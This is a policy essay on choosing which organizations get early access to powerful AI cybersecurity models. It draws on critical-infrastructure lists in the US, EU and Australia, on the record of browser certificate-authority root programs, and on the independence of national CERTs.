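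The list's current status is uncertain. In July 2026 CISA was still refining how it designates entities, according to *National Infrastructure Priority Status*, a blog post by the security vendor SealingTech and a weak source. The list also rests on a presidential memorandum, which a president can rewrite without Congress. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2022 would have given the list a firmer basis, capped it at 200 entities at first, and required the secretary to notify each entity within 30 days, with an explanation.

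### The European Union

EU rules leave officials less choice. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, lists the types of organization it covers and applies to those that are at least medium-sized, which roughly means having 50 or more staff, or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. Large organizations in what ENISA's *Sectors in scope* calls "high criticality sectors", such as energy, banking and health, are "essential entities". Most of the others are "important entities", which face lighter supervision.

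The size rule has exceptions. Registries that run top-level internet domains, such as .fr, count as essential whatever their size. A country can also add a small organization of a covered type if it is the only provider of an essential service there, or if its disruption could significantly affect public safety or health.

Each country had to draw up its list by April 17, 2025, and must review it at least every two years. Organizations send in their contact details, internet addresses and sector, and must report changes within two weeks. Countries must tell the European Commission how many organizations they have listed, but NIS2 doesn't require them to publish the names. An organization that disputes its listing has to rely on national law.

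Anyone who knows a company's size and line of business can usually work out whether NIS2 covers it. That would make it hard for a minister to leave out a hospital that meets the test or add a friend's consultancy that doesn't. But NIS2 covers far too many organizations for it to settle who should get access first when places are scarce.

### Australia

The Australian Government (2022) amended its critical infrastructure law to put extra cybersecurity duties on individual "systems of national significance". The home affairs minister designates each one after consulting its operator, which can later ask for a review.

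By March 2025 the minister had declared more than 220 such systems, including ones for energy, transport, finance, food and data storage, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Safeguarding Australia's most critical infrastructure* (2025). Lawyers Weekly's *National security laws activated to bolster critical infrastructure protection* reported that the government tells the systems' owners, but that nobody may share a declaration publicly. Australia has since changed its secrecy rules to depend more on the harm that disclosure could do, according to a factsheet from CISC, the government's critical infrastructure center. It is unclear how freely an operator could tell a foreign AI developer that its system is on the list.

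The law may change again. Global Shield Australia, an advocacy group, proposed in a submission to an independent review that the law cover data centers that host AI models and, eventually, AI models themselves. The list could then include AI developers that use it to choose customers.

Australia's list is about as long as Project Glasswing's was in June, so it is short enough to help decide who goes first. It is short because officials choose each system individually, but the list is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a minister added a system as a favor. The EU's rules cover too many organizations to help decide who goes first, but outsiders can more easily check them for favoritism.

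### The four applicants under US and EU rules

The EU column treats all four applicants as if they provided services in the EU.

| Applicant | One of the 16 US sectors? | Systemically important in the US? | Covered by NIS2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural hospital | Yes | Very unlikely | Yes, if medium-sized or larger |
| Volunteer maintainer | Unclear | No | No |
| Small testing firm abroad | No | No | Probably not |
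| Competing security vendor | Yes | Unlikely | Depends on what it sells |

A rural hospital would qualify under broad rules but probably not under narrow ones. EU law would classify a hospital with 120 staff as an important entity and one with 300 as an essential entity. In the US, a rural hospital's closure would probably not count as nationally significant, even though it would be a disaster locally.

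The volunteer maintains software that vital services use, but doesn't run a vital service. NIS2 doesn't cover people simply because they maintain a code library, no matter how many hospitals depend on it. The volunteer could argue that the library belongs to the US information technology sector, but no official would confirm that.

The testing firm protects other companies' infrastructure and has none of its own on US soil. NIS2 can cover foreign companies that serve EU customers, including providers of managed security services, but this firm is probably too small. An EU country could make an exception, though it would be hard to argue that one small testing firm is essential.

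NIS2 covers the competing vendor if it is at least medium-sized and monitors customers' networks for them. It generally doesn't cover the vendor if it only sells software for customers to install, even if the software protects just as many people.

### Operators and software makers

All of these lists cover organizations that run services better than they cover those that write the software behind them. The 2013 US order forbids the secretary to put commercial information technology products on the Section 9 list. This exclusion made some sense when the aim was to protect particular facilities, but it is a serious fault in a list for early access, where the biggest gains come from fixing a flaw once for everybody.

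Suppose 300 hospitals use the same patient-records program. A selecting body that followed the list could admit all 300 and leave out the only company able to change the code. The hospitals might each find the same flaw and then have to wait for that company to fix it.

Some software makers would still qualify because they also run services that NIS2 covers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, operate large cloud services. But Mozilla would not qualify just for making the Firefox browser.

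A selecting body could reduce the problem by asking listed operators which software they depend on most and then inviting its makers to apply. That would also bring in small suppliers that no government has heard of. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 would be a better starting point than NIS2 for choosing software makers, because it sets security rules for products and lists browsers and operating systems among the important ones. Neither approach would give volunteer maintainers much influence over the decision.

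### Small organizations and limited staff

Size limits keep regulation from overburdening small organizations, but they work badly for deciding who gets early access. They may exclude a water company with 20 employees because the paperwork would be too much for it, although it needs help more than a large utility does.

The US government is unsure about size limits too. CISA has been writing a rule on which infrastructure companies must report cyber incidents, and in February 2026 it asked for comments on its proposal to include some companies because of their size alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) noted that gaps in federal funding would probably delay the final rule. Unlike the secret lists, the final rule could give developers a public US definition to use.

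A small operator may qualify for access but be unable to use the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) said in April that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities "lack the capacity" to run such models directly. It proposed reaching them through security companies, industry organizations and government-backed programs. *Enterprise cyber adoption needs hands on the ground* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that hospitals and utilities can't simply connect their networks to an outside model, because they have old systems and strict limits on where their data can go.

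Anthropic also relies on intermediaries. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began in October, gives models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*). The founding partners include Accenture, CrowdStrike, Deloitte and Palo Alto Networks. Sabin says it is unclear how the partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing.

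Legal lists are probably more useful for deciding who should receive patches, scans and subsidies than for deciding who should operate a model. A hospital on a list could be entitled to a scan from an approved company, so the hospital would not need extra staff to run the model. Someone would still have to choose the approved companies, and the lists are of little help with that.

### Where early-access policy already uses these categories

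Executive Order 14409 already uses the category of critical infrastructure, since the White House gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of the operators that CISA should help. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community banks welcomed this. About six weeks earlier, the heads of several large banks had met senior officials and Anthropic executives at the White House to discuss Mythos, so small banks had reason to worry about being left behind.

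However, the order does not refer to the Section 9 list or to systemically important entities, and it does not require any trusted partner to be an infrastructure operator.

OpenAI uses similar categories to decide who gets priority for its $1 billion in subsidized access. The priority groups include water systems, grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, among other groups with limited resources. This is broader than most legal lists and corrects one of their main faults, the omission of open-source maintainers. But OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that applying doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding or access.

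In *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, Coker (2026) reports that more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, had signed a letter a week earlier calling for responsible access to models, especially for critical infrastructure. The letter shows wide support for putting infrastructure first, though many signatories could profit from selling the tools.

Governments are the clearest case of admission by legal status. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promised to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government entity in the United States for Daybreak Blue. These entities pay half the usual price but must apply separately for Daybreak Red. OpenAI only needs to confirm that an applicant is a government body, which leaves little room for favoritism.

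This rule can also treat similar organizations differently because of their legal status. A rural hospital owned by a county may qualify automatically, while one owned by a charity has to apply like any other organization, even though its patients and security problems are the same.

No government or major developer is known to have proposed using the Section 9 list, NIS2 or Australia's list as a formal admission rule. OpenAI came fairly close in its April plan, when it asked the US government to help identify the sectors where advanced models would do the most good. Under a formal rule based on a secret list, a developer would need a way to check an applicant's claim to be on it. With the applicant's consent, the government could answer yes or no without revealing the rest of the list. To get an unlisted company admitted this way, the government would first have to add it to the list.

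## Can a private gatekeeper be held to rules? The record of browser root programs

Anthropic and OpenAI have been choosing cyber defenders for less than a year. Browser makers, who also have no public mandate, have spent about three decades deciding which companies may vouch for websites. Their record is probably the best evidence on whether a private gatekeeper can be made to follow rules.

### What a certificate authority does

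When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website sends a certificate, a small file that links its name to an encryption key. A certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the name, then signs the certificate with its secret key and issues it. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature leads back to a CA on a built-in list, called the root store.

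Any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who can intercept internet traffic and gets a forged certificate from one careless CA could pose as almost any bank and read its customers' passwords.

No law gave browser makers the task of choosing CAs. In the 1990s, Netscape's browser needed a list of trusted CAs for encrypted connections to work, and Microsoft and Apple made lists for their own products. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind Firefox, decided it needed a formal policy and asked Hecker to lead the writing, as Hecker recounts in *Mozilla CA Certificate Metapolicy (Proposed)*. Google did not launch its root program, the process for deciding which CAs Chrome trusts, until September 2022, according to its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

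Most people's devices now rely on a list from one of these four organizations. People who dislike Google's choices can switch browsers, but few will ever know there was a choice.

### How a root program works

Under Mozilla's policy, a CA applies through a shared database and must pass an outside audit before admission and at least once a year afterwards. Mozilla holds a six-week public discussion of each application and charges no fee.

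A CA that breaks any rule must file a public incident report and answer questions about it. In August 2026 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, reported itself because one of its documents lacked a statement Google had started to require. The engineer who filed the report, aaron (2026), wrote that the organization had known about the requirement but missed the deadline.

Removal is usually gradual. Chrome accepts new certificates only if they appear in public logs, which give each one a signed timestamp. Google can therefore set a cut-off date and reject only certificates logged after it. Older ones keep working until they expire, which gives website owners time to find another CA. In an emergency, Google can block a CA's keys immediately.

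Despite all this detail, the browser makers can still decide as they choose. Mozilla doesn't have to explain its decisions on applicants and may remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". Google also reserves "sole discretion", the phrase Anthropic uses about withdrawing access. On paper, root programs are about as free as AI developers. The main restraint on them is their habit of arguing in public, where CAs, researchers and rival browser makers can check the facts.

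### The CA/Browser Forum

CAs and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body founded in 2005. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the CAs that vote and a majority of the browser makers. Google's policy describes the resulting Baseline Requirements as consensus-driven and states that no single organization, including Google, can grant exceptions.

But any browser maker can add stricter rules of its own. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. A few months later Apple announced that it would reject longer-lived certificates, and Google and Mozilla followed. Encryption Consulting notes that in April 2025 the forum approved a much bigger cut, in steps down to 47 days. By then the CAs had little reason to think that voting against a cut would prevent it.

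Browser makers still act alone. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use a common type of key. Affected websites have just over three months to get new certificates.

*Information on HARICA Incidents*, by the Czech academic network CESNET, describes the forum as "primarily controlled by" Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. In 2026, CESNET had to ask its users to replace certificates because HARICA, its supplier, had broken its own written policy. The forum's rules gave the users five days, although they had done nothing wrong.

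A shared body for early access could end up in the same position, since the developers would still control the models.

### Seven CAs that lost or never gained trust

| CA | Decision | Main stated reason | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec (US) | Google and Mozilla, 2017, with removal in stages through 2018 | Poor supervision of partners that issued certificates without proper checks | Sold its certificate business to DigiCert |
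| DarkMatter (UAE) | Mozilla, July 2019 | Credible reports of spying | Lost its appeal in February 2020 |
| TrustCor (Panama) | Mozilla, November 2022 | Ties to a company behind spyware in phone apps | Google also removed it |
| Entrust (US) | Google, June 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking and unkept promises to improve | Sold its public certificate business to Sectigo |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) | Google, May 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking and unkept promises to improve | Applied again with a new root certificate |
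| Netlock (Hungary) | Google, May 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking and unkept promises to improve | Chrome stopped trusting its new certificates |
| eMudhra (India) | All four browser makers, October 2026 | Secret keys that anyone could work out | Left the business |

### Was the evidence public?

The evidence against eMudhra was public. On October 17, 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could calculate the secret keys behind eight of its certificates from the certificates themselves. Otto (2026) explains in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* that each key should have been a number of about 77 digits but was below 256, and that one was 4. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second.

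Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within hours, Apple two days after the report and Microsoft a day later. India's IT ministry accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). The ministry could not plausibly claim that Google had invented the problem, since anyone could repeat the calculation. Public evidence revealed the weak keys, which two independent audits had missed over 18 months.

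Symantec's case also began with certificates that an outside researcher found in public records. Google then estimated that Symantec and its partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper checks. Symantec called the claim exaggerated and admitted to 127 faulty certificates. Other CAs and researchers could follow the dispute over how far the problem spread.

Public incident reports documented the individual failures of Entrust, Chunghwa and Netlock, but the decision to distrust them was a judgment. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited a "pattern of compliance failures" by Chunghwa and Netlock without listing them or explaining how many would be too many. Chunghwa replied that it had only been late in adjusting some procedures and that no keys had leaked, according to Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates*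 (2025). Taiwan's digital ministry agreed that there was no security flaw, but it blamed the company's "inadequate management and operational procedures", even though the Taiwanese state owns 35% of Chunghwa and had a strong reason to defend it.

DarkMatter and TrustCor are different, because nobody had shown that either company had misused a certificate. DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, applied to Mozilla in December 2017 and passed two yearly audits. Then, in 2019, Reuters reported that DarkMatter had hosted a hacking operation that broke into iPhones around the world. That February, Wayne Thayer, who ran Mozilla's program, opened a public discussion and acknowledged the lack of direct evidence that DarkMatter had issued bad certificates. TrustCor's troubles began when two academics traced its links to a spyware maker.

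Refusing DarkMatter was still reasonable. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that DarkMatter had a business interest in defeating encryption. The EFF expected that DarkMatter would meet the technical standards, which did not cover an applicant's history of trying to break encryption, as Venafi reported.

One participant in the discussion compared the decision to a credit score, which a lender calculates by formula to keep bias out. Another thought it was more like guaranteeing someone else's large loan, which nobody should do without being very sure of the borrower. Kathleen Wilson, the Mozilla official who made the final decision, preferred the loan comparison and regretted not having applied it to CNNIC, a Chinese CA that Mozilla had admitted despite concerns. Somebody later used certificates issued under CNNIC's root to intercept traffic.

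A root program that acts as a guarantor can turn away any CA out of caution. After the TrustCor case, Mozilla tried to narrow this discretion. Wilson (2023), in *DRAFT*, proposed written criteria to make hard cases "more deterministic". Mozilla (2023) sorted conduct into three grades: unacceptable behavior, for which it should refuse a CA outright; concerning behavior, which may add up to a refusal; and warning signs, which a CA must correct. These criteria came too late for DarkMatter, but later applicants could read them before applying.

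### Could the accused answer?

All seven companies had some chance to reply in public. Symantec negotiated with Google for months, and TrustCor and Entrust answered questions in Mozilla's forum. Chunghwa won a concession from Mozilla, which had planned for Firefox to stop trusting one of the company's old root certificates in April 2025. DIGITIMES reported that Chunghwa and Taiwan's digital ministry persuaded Mozilla that this would disrupt government websites.

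Inadequate answers also counted against a company. Google left eMudhra's last root certificate in place while it asked how the company handled its keys, then set a cut-off of November 16 because the answers did not convincingly rule out further risk, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

DarkMatter had the fullest hearing. It took part in more than four months of discussion and then appealed on six grounds, including bias, conflict of interest and discrimination against the UAE. Mozilla published a point-by-point reply, *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020). The committee called audits "a floor, not a ceiling" and found it reasonable to believe reputable news organizations over the company's denials. It answered the discrimination charge by saying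 that the policy exists to protect users, that users could still get certificates in the UAE, and that no country is entitled to its own CA.

A committee within Mozilla heard DarkMatter's appeal, so the review was not independent. The committee planned to overrule the original decision only if it was clearly wrong or the process was badly flawed, and it declined to consider the antitrust complaint. Still, DarkMatter got reasons that outsiders could criticize, which is a lot more than most rejected applicants for early access get.

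### Did the browser makers stand to gain?

Google has run its own CA, Google Trust Services, since 2017, so it competes with the companies it removes. This conflict of interest is probably small, because many certificates are free and website owners have plenty of other CAs to choose from. Symantec's certificate business went to DigiCert, and Entrust's went to Sectigo. Google also acted against Symantec when it was one of the world's largest CAs, so it was not only targeting small foreign companies.

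DarkMatter argued that Mozilla had a conflict of interest too, because it earned more than 90% of its revenue from search engine companies that also had a stake in the CA business. Mozilla's committee called the link "tenuous at best". That seems right, because one more CA in a crowded market would have made little difference to Google.

Public rules also exposed a fault in browser makers' own certificates. During the DarkMatter discussion, a participant examined the company's certificates and found that their serial numbers probably contained too little randomness. Other CAs then checked their own, and Apple, Google and GoDaddy all found the same fault and had to replace large numbers of certificates. A private review of DarkMatter would probably have missed the fault at these other companies.

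### Europe's counterattack

Governments dislike depending on these decisions. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Taiwanese legislator Ko Ju-chun called Google's announcement about Chunghwa a "nuclear disaster" in digital trust. Taiwan's government could protect itself only by adding certificates from other CAs to its websites, which it had begun doing that March.

The European Union had the power to do more. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation governs which companies may vouch for electronic signatures and identities (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining eIDAS*). A 2024 revision requires browsers to recognize "qualified" website certificates, whose issuers answer to national supervisors, and to display the verified owner's identity. Browser makers may not impose extra mandatory requirements on these certificates.

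Supporters ask why three American companies and an American nonprofit should decide which European CAs Europeans can trust. National supervisors have a legal mandate and answer to governments that voters can remove. Supporters also want people to be able to see which company runs a website. In *Who killed the EV cert?*, Lindsay (2026) blames browser makers, among others, for hiding that information. Lindsay sells services related to the EU certificates, but concedes that people are bad at noticing such labels. Google moved the labels largely for that reason.

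Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers, who signed an open letter in November 2023, objected that a single EU country could approve a CA and use it to intercept traffic across the whole union, and that browsers would have to keep trusting it. The final text partly addresses this objection by letting a browser maker take precautions against specific certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. The browser maker must notify the authorities, and the national supervisor can ask it to stop if an investigation leaves the certificate's qualified status in place.

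Under this rule, browser makers could probably still have blocked eMudhra's keys within hours, because the breach was obvious. A European company like DarkMatter would be much harder to keep out, because the case against it would rest on its other business, not on any particular certificate. A website could avoid the conflict by using the EU certificate only to show who owns the site, and an ordinary certificate to protect the connection.

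The researchers had the better argument about security, but they did not convincingly explain who gave browser makers their authority. AI developers could face the same kind of law. In June the US government made Anthropic cut off customers' access, and another government could require a developer to give access to that country's hospitals or agencies.

### What carries over to early access

In both browser root programs and early AI access programs, private companies make decisions that affect the security of people who aren't their customers. Mozilla shows that a company can publish its reasons and still act quickly in an emergency. Anthropic could do the same when it chooses Glasswing partners, but it has not published its selection criteria.

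But public evidence would be much harder to get. Certificates are recorded in public logs, so outsiders can catch a CA's mistake. Records of what a defender asks Mythos to do are held by Anthropic and the defender. An exploit's code may not reveal which model wrote it or who asked for it. Outsiders would mostly depend on the developer to report misuse, and the developer would have to admit that it had chosen a customer badly. Developers could still borrow the incident report. For each serious case of misuse, they could describe what happened, which check failed and what they changed, without naming the organization.

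Root programs also check one another. Mozilla's *Browser News* (2019) lists Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple as fellow users of its database of CAs, which lets each compare its decisions with the others'. When Google announced its program, it expected to disagree with Mozilla occasionally. Safari and Edge kept trusting Chunghwa after Chrome's decision, which showed everyone that the case was debatable. By contrast, if Anthropic refuses a testing firm that OpenAI accepts, nobody else is likely to find out.

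Root programs usually removed a CA for something it had done as a CA. A new applicant for early access has no such record, so the selecting body has to predict how it will behave, as Mozilla did with DarkMatter. Root programs relied least on rules when making such predictions. Their example is therefore more useful for deciding when to remove a defender than whom to admit.

Refusing a defender access to a model also does more harm than rejecting a CA. A website can replace a rejected CA's certificate with another one in minutes, while a hospital that two developers turn down may have no comparable model to try. A slow process would be nearly as bad as a refusal. DarkMatter waited 18 months for a decision and almost 26 for the result of its appeal, which is longer than the head start Anthropic expected defenders to have.

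Mozilla did offer DarkMatter a smaller role, selling certificates under the supervision of an established CA that would hold the keys and check that customers controlled their domains. An early access program could similarly give a defender only a model's results, through a security company that would then need monitoring. Symantec lost browsers' trust largely because of certificates its partners had issued, and a developer could likewise hold a security company responsible for what its customers do.

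## Are national cyber emergency teams independent enough to choose?

National CERTs have a public mandate, unlike the browser makers that became gatekeepers without one. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), a guide from the Dutch research organization TNO, explains that a CERT is national because it has a formal mandate to fulfill a national responsibility. *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (Morgus, Skierka and colleagues, 2015) reported that 89 countries had such a team by one count and 102 by another. This study, for the think tanks New America and the Global Public Policy Institute, is still one of the most detailed on how these teams relate to the rest of government.

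GPPi and New America (2015) compared CERTs to fire brigades and centers for disease control. A national CERT collects reports of attacks and flaws, works out what they mean and warns the organizations at risk. It therefore already knows many of its country's defenders, and may know which hospitals act on warnings. It also has practice keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready.

CERTs have contacts abroad too. In 2011 DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept a break-in secret for more than a month. Germany's CERT learned of a false DigiNotar certificate and alerted its Dutch counterpart, which took over the response. CERTs have traditionally cooperated this way, through phone calls, chats and small meetings between people who trust each other. Anthropic has no comparable way to check a small testing firm in a distant country, but the CERT there may have worked with the firm for years.

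### Where the teams sit

Morgus and colleagues recommended that a national CERT should not belong to or report directly to an intelligence or police agency. Britain soon did the opposite, moving its team into GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, in 2016. Canada and Australia made similar moves in 2018.

| Arrangement | Examples | Budget and staff | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a signals-intelligence agency | UK, Canada, Australia | The intelligence agency controls both | Defenders and spies work in one organization |
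| Under a civilian ministry | CISA (US), BSI (Germany) | The legislature votes the money, and politicians choose the leaders | Separate from the spy agencies, but can share with them |
| Under the prime minister's office | ANSSI (France) | The prime minister's office oversees both | Separate from the spy agencies, but close to the head of government |
| Independent body | JPCERT/CC (Japan) | Hires its own staff, but the government provides most of the money | Held by an organization outside the ministries |

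The British arrangement gives the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) access to GCHQ's experts and secret intelligence, but it also makes the NCSC hard for outsiders to check. The NCSC's head reports to GCHQ's director, and Britain's freedom-of-information law doesn't cover GCHQ, so a company that the NCSC turned down for early access couldn't use that law to find out why.

A civilian agency is easier for legislators and journalists to question, but ministers can pressure it. In 2022 Germany's interior minister removed the head of the BSI after a television program alleged that he was too close to a lobby group with Russian links. The ministry's later inquiry found no misconduct. The BSI also warned that year against products from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, which said the warning was political. In the United States, CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 under an administration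 that wanted a smaller agency.

France deliberately keeps ANSSI separate from its intelligence services. This is probably the best of the government arrangements for avoiding a conflict of interest over spying, but it does little to stop a prime minister from favoring a French company.

JPCERT/CC has the most formal independence of the agencies in the table, but a government can influence a team it doesn't own by paying most of its costs. Legal status is also a poor guide to independence. China's CNCERT/CC also describes itself as non-governmental, although Morgus and colleagues noted that an office of the industry ministry heads it. AusCERT, at the University of Queensland, avoids dependence on the government by charging its members fees, but it would have a reason to favor those members if it chose who got early access.

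### When the same agency wants the flaw

An intelligence agency can use an unpatched flaw to break into a foreign target's computers, but loses that ability when the software's maker fixes the flaw. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, acknowledged in 2014 that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up "an opportunity to collect crucial intelligence".

Keeping a software flaw secret can seriously harm everyone else. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw to itself for more than five years. In 2017 attackers used EternalBlue, a stolen NSA hacking tool that exploited the flaw, to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so slow patching was also partly to blame.

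If an agency like this chose who got early access, it could delay a company whose products its targets use. Suppose its spies rely on several flaws in a popular brand of router. With a powerful model, the router's maker could find and fix all of those flaws within weeks. The agency could leave the maker's application until last, and the maker would probably never learn why.

The agency could also favor defenders who promise to share what they find. It may want the findings for an innocent reason, to warn other organizations, but it can also use the flaws to write exploits. The NSA, whose director designates covered frontier models, has the same conflict.

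The US and British government committees that decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret would not solve this problem, because they review flaws the government has already found. A body that selects defenders acts earlier, by deciding who gets to look for flaws.

### What intelligence agencies add

A good counterargument is that intelligence agencies employ some of the best hackers in the world, besides having secret knowledge of attackers. Many must also protect their government's systems, so they have their own reasons to want flaws fixed. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malware spread much as EternalBlue did.

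Morgus and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They described a US system that used classified information to block malicious traffic to federal networks, which an agency without access to intelligence could not have run as well. They conceded that complete separation would limit what each side could learn. They also reported that some companies prefer to tell an intelligence agency about an attack, because it can ignore minor illegal acts that the police would have to investigate.

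But an intelligence agency's knowledge is useful even if the agency has no vote. The Dutch national CERT has had formal liaisons with both the police and the intelligence services, and Morgus and colleagues also described arrangements in which information flows only one way. An agency could tell a selecting body that an applicant was a front for a hostile state. The selecting body would then decide, and wouldn't have to tell the agency what the chosen defenders found. It would still need some staff with security clearances to judge whether the warnings were convincing.

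### China's reporting rule

In China, the law settles this conflict in the state's favor. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba followed good international practice by reporting Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source library, to the library's maintainers. But the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

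In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports could reach Chinese intelligence. The ministry shares them with CNCERT/CC, whose technical partners included an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Spies therefore had a route to unpatched flaws, though this doesn't prove that they exploited any particular report.

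A selecting body can therefore reasonably object to giving a Chinese company early access, even if it trusts the company completely. Chinese law might require the company to hand over what it found in its own products before it could fix them. Because the objection is to the law, it should apply to companies from any country with a similar one.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act contains a similar but much narrower rule than China's. From September 2026, makers of digital products must report a flaw to a national CERT and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The rule leaves out flaws that only defenders know about. Even so, the safety of the reports depends partly on how well each CERT keeps them from its country's spies.

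### Does independence make people trust a CERT more?

Morgus and colleagues concluded that close ties to police or intelligence agencies can undermine trust in a CERT. They based this on existing research, a workshop and interviews with 67 experts and practitioners. Companies may worry that the information they report will be used against them, and CERTs abroad may worry that information they share will help a foreign government spy or arrest people for what they write online. One practitioner said Western teams had complained about requests to take down websites "when the motive is clearly censorship". If one team stops sharing information for such reasons, the other may stop too.

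The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Most of the interviews were with people in the United States and Europe, and what people say about trust may differ from what they do. The researchers wrote that data were seriously lacking and proposed a regular survey of CERTs. A stronger test would be to compare how many incidents companies reported to Britain's CERT before and after it moved into GCHQ.

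One case suggests that CERTs can survive a loss of trust. In November 2015, reports suggested that the CERT Coordination Center had helped the FBI identify users of Tor, software that hides who is browsing. Some people thought the center might lose its reputation as an honest broker. Eleven years later, people who find software flaws still report them to the center, and the US government built Gold Eagle around its platform. But they may use the center because they have few alternatives, not because they trust it.

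Later academic work doesn't settle the question. *Are Cyber Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs) Redundant*, a law article, puts more weight on unclear mandates and national laws that make it hard to share data, problems an independent team would also have. Leonie Tanczer, Irina Brass and Madeline Carr were more hopeful in a 2018 article based on interviews with CERT staff. They argued that these technical experts can sometimes cooperate despite political tensions that hinder diplomats.

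### The UN norm

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorized emergency teams or knowingly support others in doing so. Under the norm, states should also not use their own teams for "malicious international activity". Pairing the two rules makes sense, since a team that takes part in attacks can hardly expect protection from them.

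The norm's text leaves several questions unanswered. Morgus and colleagues asked whether a government can make any team "authorized" simply by announcing it, and whether breaking into a team's systems without damaging them counts as harm. The norm would be even less useful against a CERT that was biased in choosing who gets early access. If a CERT gave access only to companies that shared their findings with its country's spies, it could argue that it had done nothing malicious. Even if the CERT did break the norm, an excluded company would have no court to complain to.

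### How neutral is FIRST?

FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, is a good test of whether an organization of technical experts can stay out of politics. It began in 1990, two years after the Internet Worm, one of the first attacks to spread widely online. Its members, including government teams, companies and researchers, share information about threats.

In September 2019 FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on legal advice after the US government changed its export rules. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, was unhappy about such restrictions. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* quoted him as saying that people should work "to limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders". TechNode (2019) pointed out that the suspension could put many of Huawei's users at risk, because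 the company would miss warnings from other members.

FIRST went further in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and suspended its members from Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the company's industrial security team, objected in *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision harmed the whole security community by calling "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. Kaspersky had an obvious interest in staying, but it had a point, since FIRST suspended teams based on their country without finding that each one had misused shared information.

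FIRST is incorporated in the United States and has to obey US law, and its members had good reasons to worry about sharing warnings with Russian teams during the war, so neither case shows that its staff were prejudiced. But the Huawei case shows that the government of the country where an organization is based can make the decision for it, even if the organization wants to be neutral. A selecting body based in the United States would have the same problem, even if all its board members came from other countries.

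A suspended testing firm also couldn't use FIRST membership to prove its skill to Anthropic, though its skills would be the same as before.

### Does any CERT want the job?

No national CERT is known to have asked to choose who gets early access to AI models, and several have had trouble getting access themselves. ENISA, which supports the EU's national teams, lost access to Mythos because of the US export order in June. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept theirs, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, after negotiations that BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said took five months.

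India's team, CERT-In, waited even longer. In July, Indian officials were negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Meanwhile, CERT-In was testing software with substitute models that had about 60–70% of Mythos's abilities. It had access to Mythos by early November but planned to start slowly. Officials explained that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

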